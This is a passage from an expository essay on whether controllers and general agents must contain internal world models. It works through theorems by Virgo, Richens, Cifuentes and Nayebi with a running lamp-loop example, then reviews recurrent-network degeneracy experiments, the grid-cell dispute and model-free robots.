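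Thobani's main objection is that the criteria also admit things that plainly contain no model. His first example is a bicycle with a suspension spring, riding over bumpy ground. The environment is the height of the ground under the front wheel and the change in height to the next step, the plant is the frame, and the controller is the spring. Regulation is perfect when the bicycle is level. Thobani stipulates that the change in height halves at each step until it is below 0.1, and then becomes zero. If the ground starts at height 0 and first rises by 0.8, the heights are 0, 0.8, 1.2, 1.4, 1.5 and 1.55, after which the ground is flat. The height of the ground determines the force on the spring, which determines the spring's length, and different heights give different lengths. Since the ground changes by a fixed rule, so does the spring. The example satisfies all four assumptions and both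 criteria.

The spring is still not a model of the ground in any ordinary sense. Its length matches the terrain only because the ground pushes on it, and nothing uses that length to predict the terrain. The spring also cannot respond to terrain before the wheel reaches it, because all its information arrives through the wheel, moment by moment.

One could respond by requiring that the environment have no effect on the controller while regulation is perfect. Thobani answers with the example of a rock on a beach where the waves alternate between high and low. If the first wave is high, it throws the rock up the beach, out of reach, and if it is low, it drags the rock down to the seabed. After that the waves do not affect the rock, but regular emissions of radiation inside it serve as a clock that is in a new state at every moment. We can work out the height of the current wave from the rock's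 location and the state of the clock. The wave is high, for example, when the rock is on the beach at an even time or on the seabed at an odd time. If we group the rock's states by the wave height they correspond to, the groups match the wave heights one-to-one and alternate as the waves do.

To predict waves from the rock, someone would have to know which group its present state belongs to. Thobani argues that this would take an infinitely long list unless the clock states in each group had something physical in common. If the clock showed whether the time was odd or even, a bather could use the rock as a wave table, but the rock still could not use itself as one. He suggests that the principle leaves out the requirement that a model make predictions that a controller or a person can use to succeed at something. He doesn't require a model to be able to run entirely without input. His proposal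 treats use as a condition on having a model, much as some philosophers treat it as a condition on having content, and he leaves the details to future work.

### Beliefs that an observer can attribute

Baltieri and colleagues also show that an internal model in their sense can be redescribed as a set of beliefs that change over time, although in this special case the readings don't affect how the beliefs change. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) drops that restriction and defines a model in terms of beliefs. Its theorem covers every good regulator, including P and Q, and doesn't require error feedback or detectability. It applies to deterministic systems that change in discrete steps.

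The combined state of a controller and its environment is a pair (*x*, *y*), where *x* is the controller's state and *y* the environment's. An observer chooses a good set *G* of pairs to express what the controller should achieve. A *regulating set* *V* is a nonempty subset of *G* that is forward-closed, meaning that the system never leaves *V* once inside. The controller is a good regulator if such a set exists. On the lamp loop, let *x* be the state that the robot carries into cell *y*, and let *G* contain the pairs for which the robot then does the right thing. The four pairs that P goes through on each lap form a regulating set: bit 0 with cells 1 and 3, and bit 1 with cells 2 and 0.

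A belief map *ψ* assigns to each controller state *x* a set *ψ*(*x*) of environment states, which the observer interprets as the possibilities that the controller has not ruled out. The map is *consistent* if the beliefs change as a careful reasoner's would. To check this, take the states in *ψ*(*x*), discard those that could not have produced the new reading, and move the rest on by one step. The resulting states must all lie within the set that *ψ* assigns to the controller's next state. That set may also contain other states, because the definition allows a controller to forget. (In their main version, the controller's action depends only on its state. Letting it depend on the reading as well, as in the lamp loop, takes only small changes.)

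A regulating set *V* directly gives a belief map *ψ*, where *ψ*(*x*) contains every *y* for which (*x*, *y*) is in *V*. Normal laps give the following beliefs for the three lamp controllers.

| Controller | State on entering a cell | Cells that the observer's belief map assigns |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 1 or 3 |
| P | 1 | 2 or 0 |
| Q | lamp one step back | 1 |
| Q | lamp two steps back | 2 |
| Q | rest | 3 or 0 |
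| R | *n* | *n* |

Suppose P's bit is 1 and the reading is lit. Only cell 0 is lit, so a careful reasoner would conclude that the robot will enter cell 1 next. P's bit becomes 0, which the map pairs with "1 or 3". P has lost information, but the attributed belief is still true.

The proof mostly consists of rewriting the definitions. *V* is forward-closed if, whenever (*x*, *y*) is in *V*, the next pair is too. The belief map is consistent if, whenever *y* is in *ψ*(*x*), the next environment state is in the set that *ψ* assigns to the next controller state. These conditions are the same, because "*y* is in *ψ*(*x*)" means "(*x*, *y*) is in *V*". The good set can similarly be rewritten as a map from each controller state to the environment states in which the controller's goal is satisfied. A controller is therefore a good regulator exactly when an observer can attribute to it consistent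 beliefs according to which its goal is always satisfied.

The theorem is general enough to cover very simple objects, such as Virgo and colleagues' doorstop, which has one state and neither senses nor acts. If the doorstop works, an observer can attribute to it an unchanging belief that the door is somewhere in the regulating set. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and see no need to take it seriously. At the other extreme is a detective who questions witnesses and eliminates suspects, and whose attributed beliefs would change with each clue. Many simple robots in artificial-life research fall between the two. Virgo and colleagues use this range to explain why some robots seem to manage without a model, and for the same reason they reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers should always begin by building one. They do not yet have a measure of how far an interpretation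 is from being trivial.

The model depends partly on the observer, who decides where the controller ends, what its purpose is and which regulating set to use. Choosing a different regulating set can change the beliefs attributed to the same controller. P's good set has a fifth pair, bit 0 with cell 0, because a lit reading silences P whatever its bit is. From there the robot enters cell 1 with bit 0, so all five pairs also form a regulating set. An observer who uses this larger set assigns cells 0, 1 and 3 to bit 0, instead of only 1 and 3.

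The modelled environment need not be the real one either. Q beeps only in cell 2 on the six-cell loop too, so an observer could equally say that Q models six cells, with "rest" standing for cells 3, 4, 5 or 0. Q's dynamics therefore permit at least two interpretations, with different numbers of cells. Virgo and colleagues maintain that the choice of interpretation is not arbitrary, since the controller's dynamics determine which ones are possible, but in Q's case they leave more than one.

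### Reading transition probabilities from a policy

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, use a much stronger definition. They define a world model as an estimate, with a known limit on its error, of the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state. They do not accept Conant and Ashby's kind of model as meaningful evidence, because it may respond to every state in the same way. Their theorem shows how to estimate the transition probabilities from an agent's choices alone.

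The environment has finitely many states, which the agent can observe fully. Its transition probabilities do not change over time, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent's policy is deterministic and takes a goal as part of its input. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals to achieve in order, or several such sequences joined by "or", and its depth is the length of the longest sequence. For every goal of depth up to *n*, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible.

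To estimate a particular *p*, Richens and colleagues give the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Both require it to go to *s* and take action *a*, *n* times over. To meet the first goal, the agent must land in *s′* at most *k* times, and to meet the second, more than *k* times. The agent's first move shows which goal it is attempting. They repeat the choice with different values of *k* and look for the value at which the agent switches goals.

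Suppose that *p* = 0.3 and there are ten trials. The chance of at most two landings is 38%, so an optimal agent chooses "more than two". The chance of at most three is 65%, so at *k* = 3 it chooses "at most three". The switch at *k* = 3 means that the median number of landings is 3, which puts *p* near 0.3. More trials make the estimate more precise. An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but only where the chances are similar. An agent with *δ* = 0.4 could wrongly choose "at most two", since 38% is more than 0.6 times the 62% chance of the alternative, but it could not choose "more than three", since 35% is less than 0.6 times 65%.

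The general limit on the error is √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))). With *p* = 0.3, *n* = 101 and *δ* = 0.1, it is about 0.07. For any fixed *δ* below 1, increasing the goal depth *n* makes the limit as small as we like. Rare events are an exception in practice. If *p* is 0.001, the same *n* and *δ* give a limit of about 0.005, which is larger than *p* itself, so the agent's model could assign the transition a probability of zero and still be within the limit.

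Richens and colleagues also prove that depth is essential, because the behavior of an agent that is optimal only for goals about the very next state gives no information about the probabilities. They tested the extraction on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error of the extracted model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*.

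Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided that *δ* is below one half. An agent that tosses a coin between the two goals always achieves at least half of the best possible success, so at *δ* = ½ its choices need not reveal anything about the environment. Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough for deterministic agents. An optimal agent choosing between landing in *s′* once and failing to land there *n* times in a row compares *p*, the probability of landing, with (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.3, it prefers three failures (34%) to one landing, but one landing to four failures (24%). These two choices place *p* between 0.276 and 0.318.

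In Cifuentes's extension to partial observability, the theorem holds even if all the states look the same to the agent. Cifuentes calls this counterintuitive and explains it by the way the goals are stated. They refer to the hidden states, so an agent can achieve one without ever knowing that it has. Because there is no time penalty, the agent can wander at random after its first move until it has made all its trials. Only the first move requires knowledge. That move is effectively a bet on *p*, although the agent's sensors may provide no evidence about *p*. If the goals instead refer to what the agent observes, the theorem fails, because an agent that sees the same thing everywhere can be optimal without knowing anything about the hidden states. Cifuentes suggests that a time penalty might also make the theorem fail.

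### Betting, regret and memory

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) requires an agent to be competent on average instead of on every goal. He treats each goal as a bet between two outcomes, one of which must happen. Let the better bet win with probability ½ + *m*, where *m* is the margin, and let the agent choose the worse bet with probability *w*. Choosing the worse bet lowers its chance of winning by 2*m*. Its normalised regret, the fraction of the best possible success that it gives up, is therefore *w* × 2*m*/(½ + *m*), or *w* × 4*m*/(1 + 2*m*). An agent with low regret therefore rarely chooses the worse bet unless the margin is small.

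For environments that the agent observes fully, Nayebi uses bets of the same kind as Richens and colleagues, on whether *n* trials will produce more than *k* landings. The estimate of *p* comes from adding up, over all *k*, the agent's probabilities of betting on "more than *k*". If *δ* now stands for the average regret, the average error of these estimates is at most

*t*/√*n* + *δ*/*c*,

plus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. Here *c* = 4*γ*/(1 + 2*γ*) and *t* = √((1 + 2*γ*)/(1 − 2*γ*)), and *γ* is a cut-off between 0 and ½ that whoever applies the theorem can choose. Bets with a margin below *γ* count as too close to call. They occur only when *k* is within *t* standard deviations of the expected number of landings, and *t*/√*n* allows for the agent getting all of them wrong. The other term, *δ*/*c*, limits its mistakes on the clearer bets.

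If *γ* = ¼, *n* = 400 and *δ* = 0.02, then *t* = √3 and *c* = 2/3, so the two terms are 1.73/20 ≈ 0.087 and 0.02 × 1.5 = 0.03. The average error is therefore at most about 0.12, not counting the 1/*n* term.

Whether this is a good estimate depends on the size of the environment, because the average is over all combinations of *s*, *a* and *s′*. In an environment with 20 states, the probabilities of the 20 possible results of an action add up to 1, so they average 0.05. Guessing zero for every probability would therefore give an average error of 0.05, well within the limit of 0.12. Nayebi also gives a tighter version in which the first term shrinks for probabilities near 0 or 1, but the 0.03 remains. Deeper goals do not remove it either, since with *n* = 40,000 the first term falls to about 0.009 but the second is still 0.03. In the result of Richens and colleagues, by contrast, deeper goals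 can compensate for any *δ* below 1. An agent that only has to do well on average may fail to learn anything about some transitions.

Under partial observability, Nayebi's bets are about what the agent will observe, which avoids the oddity in Cifuentes's version. A test consists of a series of actions and a set of possible observations, and the agent bets on whether those actions will lead to one of those observations. The agent's *predictive state* after a given history is the list of probabilities for all such tests. Low average regret implies that the agent usually bets correctly when the odds are not close to even, but not that anyone can recover the probabilities from its bets. For example, the best bet is rain whether the probability of rain is 0.6 or 0.9. Nayebi constructs two environments, each with four hidden states, in which every test has the same best bet in both environments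 after a certain history, although the probabilities differ.

Recovery becomes possible if the agent must also choose between betting on a test and entering a lottery with a stated chance of winning. The chance at which it switches to the lottery reveals its probability for the test. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and no regret, the mean squared error is at most 0.0025, equivalent to a root-mean-square error of at most 0.05.

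Another theorem concerns the agent's memory directly. Suppose two histories end in the same observation, but the best bets after them are opposite, each clearly better than the alternative. An agent whose memory is the same after both histories must bet the same way, so it will do badly after at least one of them. On the lamp loop, P's bit is 1 after the robot leaves cell 1 and after it leaves cell 3, and the last reading is dark in both cases. If P had to bet on whether the next cell would be lit, its chance of being right after one history would equal its chance of being wrong after the other, so its average regret over the two would be ½ however it chose.

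Nayebi uses this to derive a result about two agents whose average regret on the same set of tests shrinks towards zero. The result assumes that neither agent's memory distinguishes histories that call for the same clear bets, and that any two histories that call for different bets are sometimes tested. Under these assumptions, the two memories distinguish exactly the same histories, so each is an invertible recoding of the other. Nayebi connects this with the contravariance principle, the idea that harder tasks have fewer solutions.

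The result depends heavily on the assumption that memories draw no unnecessary distinctions, as it did for minimal controllers. The assumption is also harder to satisfy than it looks, because Nayebi treats memory as any function of the history and doesn't require that an agent be able to update it step by step. If the only question is whether to beep now, histories that end in cells 0, 1 and 3 all require the same answer, so a minimal memory would merge them. But no controller could run on that memory alone, because the memory and a further dark reading would not determine whether the robot was in cell 1 or cell 2. A working controller may have to keep distinctions that affect only its later actions.

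### What a policy reveals and what a controller uses

An agent might face only eleven choices, each between "at most *k*" and "more than *k*" landings in ten trials, for *k* from 0 to 10. Its first moves could come from an eleven-row table that gives "more than *k*" for the first three rows and "at most *k*" for the rest. The method of Richens and colleagues would recover *p* ≈ 0.3 from this table, but the agent consults only one row at a time, and no row contains *p*. Another agent might store the number 0.3 and calculate the better choice whenever it receives a goal. Both agents would make the same first moves, so the method would give the same estimate of *p* for both. If someone changed the stored number to 0.6, the second agent would base all its choices on the new value, whereas changing one row of the table would affect only one choice.

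Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem proves only that a policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it, for example to plan. By Thobani's standard the table would not qualify as a model, because the agent never uses its rows together to predict anything. Storage limits give good reason to doubt that a very general agent could work from a table. By Cifuentes's count, even the simpler goals number around 2 to the power 2,000 for an environment with 20 states, 5 actions and a depth of 10. No physical memory could hold a separate row for each, so the agent would have to calculate its choices from something more compact. This argument is plausible, but it does not follow from the theorems, whose proofs need only a small subset of the goals.

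The extracted probabilities may also not count as part of an internal state. The table agent's knowledge of *p* is entirely in its fixed policy, not in anything it carries from one moment to the next. Nayebi's result about memory is more relevant to internal states, because it shows that histories which call for different confident bets must leave the agent in different states.

Even that result applies only to distinctions that the goals test, as Nayebi stresses. The beeping task doesn't require P to predict the lamp, so P doesn't need to distinguish cell 1 from cell 3. If we add a bet on whether the next cell will be lit, P and Q fail. R passes, as do the controller that counts from 0 to 7 over two laps and one that stores four yes-or-no predictions instead of a number.

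## Experiments that train many networks on one task

Theorems about minimal or competent controllers usually allow several controllers and do not determine which of them training will produce. Researchers investigate this by training many networks on the same task from different random starting weights and comparing the results. If the networks all develop similar internal representations, training produces a narrower range of solutions than the task allows.

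Most of these experiments use recurrent networks of the kind described earlier. Each unit adds the network's current activity, weighted by the recurrent weights, to the new input, weighted by the input weights, and squashes the sum. Output weights then convert the units' activity into an answer. Training is supervised, so the experimenters supply the correct answers and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

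### Shared fixed points, different geometry

In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks. They used every combination of four architectures, two activation functions, three sizes and four strengths of penalty on large weights, and trained each combination from 30 random starts. One architecture was plain, and the other three were "gated", with extra components that control how much of the old state to keep.

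One of the tasks was the three-bit flip-flop. Each of three input channels occasionally delivers a pulse of +1 or −1, and the network must keep reporting the value of each channel's latest pulse. A typical trained network had eight stable fixed points, one for each possible answer. A fixed point is a state that does not change while the input is zero, and it is stable if activity returns to it after a small push. The eight points lay roughly at the corners of a cube, and unstable fixed points between them routed activity from one corner to another when a pulse arrived.

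Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared the networks using singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA). This method discards the directions in which each network's activity hardly varies, then finds the weighted sums of one network's activities that correlate most strongly with weighted sums of the other's. By this measure, the networks clustered by architecture and activation function. The researchers also compared graphs of each network's fixed points, with links showing how often activity pushed slightly away from one point ended up at another. These graphs were very similar across architectures.

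The agreement was incomplete. To compare graphs, Maheswaranathan and colleagues had to leave out flip-flop networks whose number of fixed points differed from the most common one. The excluded networks were less than 10% of the population, but they differed in the very structure the graphs were meant to capture. On another task, adding up one of two noisy inputs, the networks stored the running total as a position along a line of fixed points. Plain networks represented the total in a single dimension, while gated networks spread it over many. The graphs for this task also clustered somewhat by squashing function.

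On the adding task, SVCCA could also score trained networks as more similar to untrained networks than to trained networks with a different activation function. A high score may therefore have little to do with whether both networks can do the task.

### Solutions that differ outside training

Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They began with a network of two units that starts in state (1, 0) and must be in state (0, 1) at time 10. Among 10,000 trained networks, they found several kinds of solution. Some networks settle near the target, some circle in a loop that passes close to it, and some pass through it once and then fade to zero. All are in the required state at time 10, and the task doesn't specify what happens afterwards.

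They then trained 400 plain networks on each of three larger tasks. In one, a "Ready" pulse and a "Set" pulse arrive 20 to 50 time steps apart, and the network must produce a "Go" pulse the same interval after Set. In one network, activity after Ready follows a path that ends in a Go pulse. The Set pulse moves the activity back to an earlier point on this path, so that the rest of the path takes the right amount of time. Another network uses separate regions of its activity space for the two intervals, and its activity travels round a closed loop until Set arrives.

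During training, both networks answer correctly because Set always arrives within 50 steps. If Set comes much later, the network with the single path produces Go before Set arrives. Enlarging the lamp loop from four cells to six was the same kind of test, and it distinguished P from Q.

Turner and colleagues reduced each network's dynamics to a small graph that shows how inputs and the passage of time lead from one output to the next. Four graphs covered 93% of the 400 networks on the interval task. Activity recorded during ordinary training trials predicted a network's type better than chance but did not distinguish two types that differ only after the Go pulse. Architecture affected which types appeared, and the most common type in one gated architecture did not occur in any of the 400 plain networks.

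Turner and colleagues conjecture that their disagreement with Maheswaranathan and colleagues arises partly because they tested networks with unexpected inputs and partly because the two groups chose different tasks. The flip-flop task requires an informative output at every moment, while the interval task requires one only at the end of a trial, so the network is less constrained until then. This explanation is consistent with their finding that networks trained on the adding task differed in degree but not in kind.

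### Harder tasks, more similar dynamics

Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins proposed a general rule about such differences, the contravariance principle. According to this principle, solutions to a task vary less as the task becomes harder, because fewer systems can meet the stricter demands. This is plausible, but Turner and colleagues point out that a complex task might also allow more algorithms.

Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, tested the principle on 3,400 plain recurrent networks, 50 per condition. The four tasks were the flip-flop, comparing the sizes of two pulses separated by a delay, producing a sine wave of a requested frequency, and path integration (tracking position by adding up one's own movements). Training stopped soon after a network's error fell below a threshold set for its task,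 so the networks in a comparison performed about equally well. Huang and colleagues then measured each group's degeneracy at three levels.

To measure how much behaviour varied, they tested the networks on trials twice as long as those in training (for pulse comparison, they doubled only the delay) and took the standard deviation of the errors across networks. This measure captures differences in the size of the errors but not in their kind. On the six-cell lamp loop, a controller that wrongly beeps in cell 4 and one that wrongly beeps in cell 5 each make one mistake per lap, so they would count as alike.

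For dynamics, they used dynamical similarity analysis (DSA). The method combines a network's activity at each moment with its activity at several earlier moments, and finds the matrix *A* that best predicts the next combined state from the present one. Including the earlier moments helps a linear rule to approximate nonlinear dynamics. The distance between two networks is

*d* = min over *C* of ‖*A*₁ − *CA*₂*C*⁻¹‖,

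where *C* ranges over rotations and reflections, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Even two samples of activity from one network give a distance slightly above zero, but the distances between different networks were about ten times larger on average.

To compare weights, they renumbered one network's units to match the other's as closely as possible, then measured the remaining difference between the recurrent weights in the same way. The distance between a network and a renumbered copy of itself is therefore zero.

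They made the tasks harder by adding independent channels, up to 32 in the flip-flop. For pulse comparison they also tried a longer delay and an extra output that reported the size of the difference. All these changes made the networks' dynamics more alike and their errors on longer trials vary less, but made their weights differ more. The same pattern in dynamics and weights appeared in a gated architecture on the sine task and in networks that learned to predict a chaotic system. The table gives the effects of all the factors they varied.

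| Factor increased | Dynamics | Weights | Errors on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task difficulty | more alike | less alike | more alike |
| Feature learning | more alike | less alike | less alike |
| Network size | more alike | more alike | more alike |
| Regularisation | more alike | more alike | more alike |

Feature learning is the degree to which training reshapes a network's internal responses. A "lazy" network keeps most of the random responses it started with and learns to use them. Huang and colleagues found that harder tasks make networks less lazy, so their weights move further from their random starting points and differ more between networks. When they increased feature learning directly, through a setting that scales down the network's output, the dynamics again became more alike and the weights less alike.

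But errors on longer trials became more varied, possibly because the networks had overfitted the training trials. Networks with more similar dynamics on training trials can therefore differ more on other trials.

The distance between the networks' weights is not scaled by the size of the weights. Doubling every weight in two networks would double the distance between them without changing their patterns of connections. Harder tasks produced larger weight changes, so some of the increase in distance may reflect larger weights.

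To study network size, Huang and colleagues had to hold feature learning constant, because wider networks otherwise tend to do less of it, which can make their dynamics less alike. Regularisation here means adding a penalty to the training error. One version pushes many weights to zero, and another pushes the recurrent weights towards a few dominant patterns. Both probably work by removing activity that the task doesn't need and that would otherwise differ between networks.

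Huang and colleagues present their results as support for the contravariance principle. The results support it at the level of dynamics but contradict it at the level of weights, so the principle is incomplete unless it specifies the level. The experiments also sample only the solutions that a training procedure finds from certain starting points. The principle is about all the solutions that exist, and there may be many that training rarely or never reaches.

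### Why noise in the weights restores task structure

Braun and colleagues describe every set of weights that gives a two-layer linear network the lowest possible training error, whether or not training would find it. Most of these solutions place almost no restriction on the hidden activity (the activity between the two layers). In one example, the hidden patterns for a set of items form the outline of an elephant, and the network still gives the right answers.

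Some solutions do reflect the task. Braun and colleagues single out those that minimise the combined size of the hidden activity and the output weights. In these solutions, the similarities between hidden patterns depend only on the training data. In one example task, the network receives an arbitrary code for each item and must report the item's place in a branching hierarchy. Items on nearby branches then have similar hidden patterns. The activity of individual units still looks unstructured, because rotating all the patterns together preserves their similarities.

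A small example shows why noise in the weights favours such solutions. Suppose a network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs must copy the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1). It can do this if the weight matrices *W*₁ and *W*₂ are both the identity, or if *W*₁ = [[1, 1], [0, 1]] and *W*₂ = [[1, −1], [0, 1]], which uses the same change of basis as the linear controllers earlier. The hidden patterns are at right angles in the first network and at 45 degrees in the second.

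If we add noise *ξ* to the inputs, both networks output *x* + *ξ*, because only the product *W*₂*W*₁ matters. Low error on new data can't favour either network for the same reason. But if we add independent noise of variance *σ*² to every weight, the expected squared error is

*σ*²(‖*W*₁‖² + ‖*W*₂‖²) + 4*σ*⁴.

The sum in brackets is 4 for the first network and 6 for the second. Noise in the output weights does more damage when the hidden activity is large, and noise in the first layer does more damage when the output weights are large. The two layers must multiply to the identity, so neither can shrink without the other growing. The sum reaches its minimum of 4 only when *W*₁ is a rotation or reflection, which always puts the hidden patterns at right angles.

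Braun and colleagues suggest that a need for robust weights may explain why brains and artificial networks often have similar representations. Training methods that favour small weights could have the same effect. This fits Huang and colleagues' finding that regularisation makes networks more alike, although they used other penalties and nonlinear networks.

Braun and colleagues also tested a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden units that classified handwritten digits. They changed its weights until the hidden activity for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted class of any training image. In other tests they rescaled units, duplicated them, or added units with no effect on the output, like the unused third number in the linear controllers. These changes preserved the output exactly, but noise in the weights then raised the test error faster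 than in the original network. The increase was smaller with duplicated units because some of the noise averaged out.

### What each measure treats as the same

Every measure of similarity ignores certain differences, and researchers decide which ones when they choose the measure, before seeing any results. SVCCA ignores any reversible linear transformation of the activity it keeps. It also ignores the order of events, so shuffling the time steps of both recordings in the same way would not change the score. DSA compares how one state leads to the next and ignores only rotations and reflections. The weight distance ignores how the units are numbered and leaves out the input and output weights.

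The linear controllers from the discussion of recoding show how much this can matter. The original updates its state with *A* = diag(0.5, 0.2), and the recoded version uses *A′* = [[0.5, −0.3], [0, 0.2]]. A third controller keeps the original's input and output weights but uses diag(0.5, 0.3), so its second memory fades more slowly and its actions differ. The table compares the original with each of the others. The DSA values come from applying the formula directly to the update matrices. The correlation measure is one minus the average canonical correlation when the readings are random, with no directions discarded.

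| Measure | Original and recoded (same behaviour) | Original and altered (different behaviour) |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical correlation distance | 0 | 0.003 |
| DSA distance | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Weight distance | 0.30 | 0.10 |

By the DSA and weight distances, the original is closer to the controller that behaves differently than to the one that behaves identically. The correlation measure gets the order right, but a gap of 0.003 would be easy to miss in real data. Comparing fixed points would not help, because each controller has just one, at zero. (The example is somewhat unfair to DSA, because most nonlinear networks could not undergo this recoding and keep the same form.)

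The main results also depended on the choice of measure. When Huang and colleagues used SVCCA instead of DSA, the factors in their table no longer had consistent effects. They argue that recurrent networks compute through changes over time, which SVCCA does not capture. That is a good reason to prefer DSA for their question, but "more alike" in their results then means more alike in how network activity changes over time.

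Braun and colleagues found related problems in two methods common in neuroscience. One tests how well weighted sums of one network's activity predict another's. Its score depended more on the kinds of solution the networks used than on whether they computed the same function. The other, representational similarity analysis, compares the similarities among one network's activity patterns with those among another's. Its scores varied unpredictably for networks whose hidden activity the task does not constrain, even between networks that computed the same function.

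### Whether path integration produces grid cells

A dispute about grid cells depends on similar choices. Grid cells are neurons in the medial entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus. Each fires at places that form a triangular lattice over the ground an animal explores. Grid cells are grouped into modules. Cells in the same module share a lattice spacing and orientation, and the spacing grows by a factor of roughly 1.4 from one module to the next. Many neuroscientists think these cells support path integration.

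In 2018, Christopher Cueva and Xue-Xin Wei's *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks* and a separate study by Andrea Banino and colleagues reported grid-like units in networks trained to track position. This suggested that the task might explain grid cells. Li, Deng and Wang's *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (2020) reported grid-like units in networks that navigated with the help of vision, and similar behaviour in networks trained on non-spatial tasks. They added that the navigation results required "a proper setting of training parameters".

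Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, tested how much depends on such settings. They trained more than 11,000 networks to track position in a simulated arena 2.2 metres square. Most learned to do so with an error below 10 centimetres, but few had grid-like units. Both the criterion and the search favoured finding them. A network counted as possibly having grid cells if even one unit scored above a threshold, and the search concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grid cells before.

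The results depended most on how the networks had to report position. Grid cells appeared when each target unit's response had a central peak surrounded by a dip, but not when the target was a pair of coordinates or a set of units whose responses peaked at one place and simply weakened with distance. Subtracting a broad bump from a narrow one produces the peak and surrounding dip. The subtraction weakens both very gradual and very sharp spatial variation, so the target already favours a certain spacing.

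Even this shape did not always produce grids. Several earlier papers described a difference between two bell-shaped curves of equal height, but their code used normalised curves, and the version in the text did not produce grids. Schaeffer and colleagues then varied the heights of the curves within the range where an existing theory predicted grids. One of the 1,086 runs scored higher than networks trained with the normalised version, and two other runs with the same settings but different random starts did not.

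When grids appeared, their spacing depended on the width of the target responses, which the programmer had chosen. Almost all the networks also had only one module. The spacings therefore can't serve as predictions about the brain.

*If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review of theories about the purpose of grid cells, gives a more favourable account. It describes several models in which training for path integration produces a module of grid cells. In these models, requiring an efficient code of position is enough to produce hexagonal patterns, but different cells' patterns point in different directions until path integration is added, which aligns them. The review also notes that none of these networks has reproduced the mechanism in standard hand-built models, which relies on cells that combine a grid response with other information. To address the missing modules,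 *Self-supervised learning of representations for space generates multi-modular grid cells* (2023), by Fiete and collaborators, replaced supervised targets with a self-supervised training objective.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. One of the review's main examples uses targets with a central peak and a surrounding dip, so it doesn't show that path integration alone is enough to produce grid cells. The small share of networks with grid cells in Schaeffer and colleagues' sweep depends on which settings the experimenters included, so it is not the probability that a "typical" network would develop them. Their more secure finding is that thousands of networks can integrate paths accurately without grid cells. Path integration therefore doesn't determine the encoding, and a lattice appears only when something else favours it, such as the form of the output.

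### Networks that do not affect their own inputs

In nearly all these experiments, the network's answers have no effect on what it receives next. The path-integrating networks get velocities from trajectories that the experimenters generated in advance, so a network that misjudges its position still follows the prescribed route. The flip-flop's pulses arrive at random whatever the network reports. These networks have internal states and outputs but don't act on an environment. (The lamp task is similar in this respect, because beeping doesn't move the robot.)

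Letting a network act could increase or decrease degeneracy. If a robot used its position estimate to decide where to turn, a wrong estimate would take it to different places, where it would receive inputs that no prepared trajectory contained. Two networks that look equivalent on fixed trajectories could therefore behave differently when they act. But acting can also make some distinctions unnecessary, as it did for the robot that steered itself past red and green gates. Neither effect can appear when the inputs are fixed in advance, so the spreads that Huang and colleagues measured may not apply to controllers that act.

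## Experiments with agents that act in an environment

When a controller's actions affect its later readings, its body or surroundings can store information that it would otherwise have to store internally. Suppose the robot in the lamp loop also has an antenna that it can raise or lower, and a sensor that registers the antenna's position. In a lit cell, the robot lowers the antenna and stays silent. In a dark cell with the antenna down, it raises the antenna and stays silent. In a dark cell with the antenna up, it beeps and lowers the antenna. The antenna is up whenever P's bit would be 1, so the robot beeps only in cell 2.

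This controller has no memory. Its action depends only on the current readings, which include the antenna's position. The antenna is part of the body, and therefore of the environment, but someone who counted it as part of the controller would say that the robot carries one bit. The task requires something in the loop to differ between cell 1 and cell 2, and leaves open whether that difference is inside the controller. (Nayebi's result about memory still holds, because it concerns histories that end in the same observation, and the antenna makes the observations differ.)

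*G-systems and 4E Cognitive Science* describes an imaginary animal that stores information in a similar way. The animal has a soft body, four tentacles and a hard beak, and it can escape through a hole only if the beak fits. Its tentacles are as thick as its beak, so if a tentacle reaches far enough through a hole to bend on the other side, the animal can escape through that hole. It leaves the tentacle there while it feeds, and pulls itself through when it smells a predator. It needs no internal record of where the exit is, because its tentacle is already in the hole.

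### Robots without a central model

Two researchers contributed much to the idea that an agent can behave competently without a model. One of them, the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg, described imaginary vehicles in 1984 whose sensors connect directly to their motors. One vehicle has a light sensor on each side, wired to the wheel on the opposite side. The sensor nearer a lamp makes the opposite wheel turn faster, so the vehicle turns towards the lamp and follows the lamp if it moves.

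Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, built real robots on related principles and defended them in "Intelligence without Representation" (1991). Müller (2007), in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, describes one of these robots, Allen, whose control system had three layers. The first kept Allen from hitting things, the second made it wander, and the third sent it to explore distant places. No part of Allen kept a general description of its surroundings for the others to consult. Brooks's slogan was that "the world is its own best model", meaning that a robot can look again instead of remembering.

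Braitenberg's vehicle proves that reaching a visible lamp doesn't require a map, because the vehicle has nowhere to store one. The proof doesn't extend to other tasks, such as returning to a place that is out of sight. Another of Brooks's robots, Toto, built a graph of places as it wandered and kept track of where it was on the graph. Brooks himself called the graph a map. Müller concludes that Brooks's approach was distinctive because it rejected central control, and that Brooks's robots had as much or as little representation as traditional AI systems.

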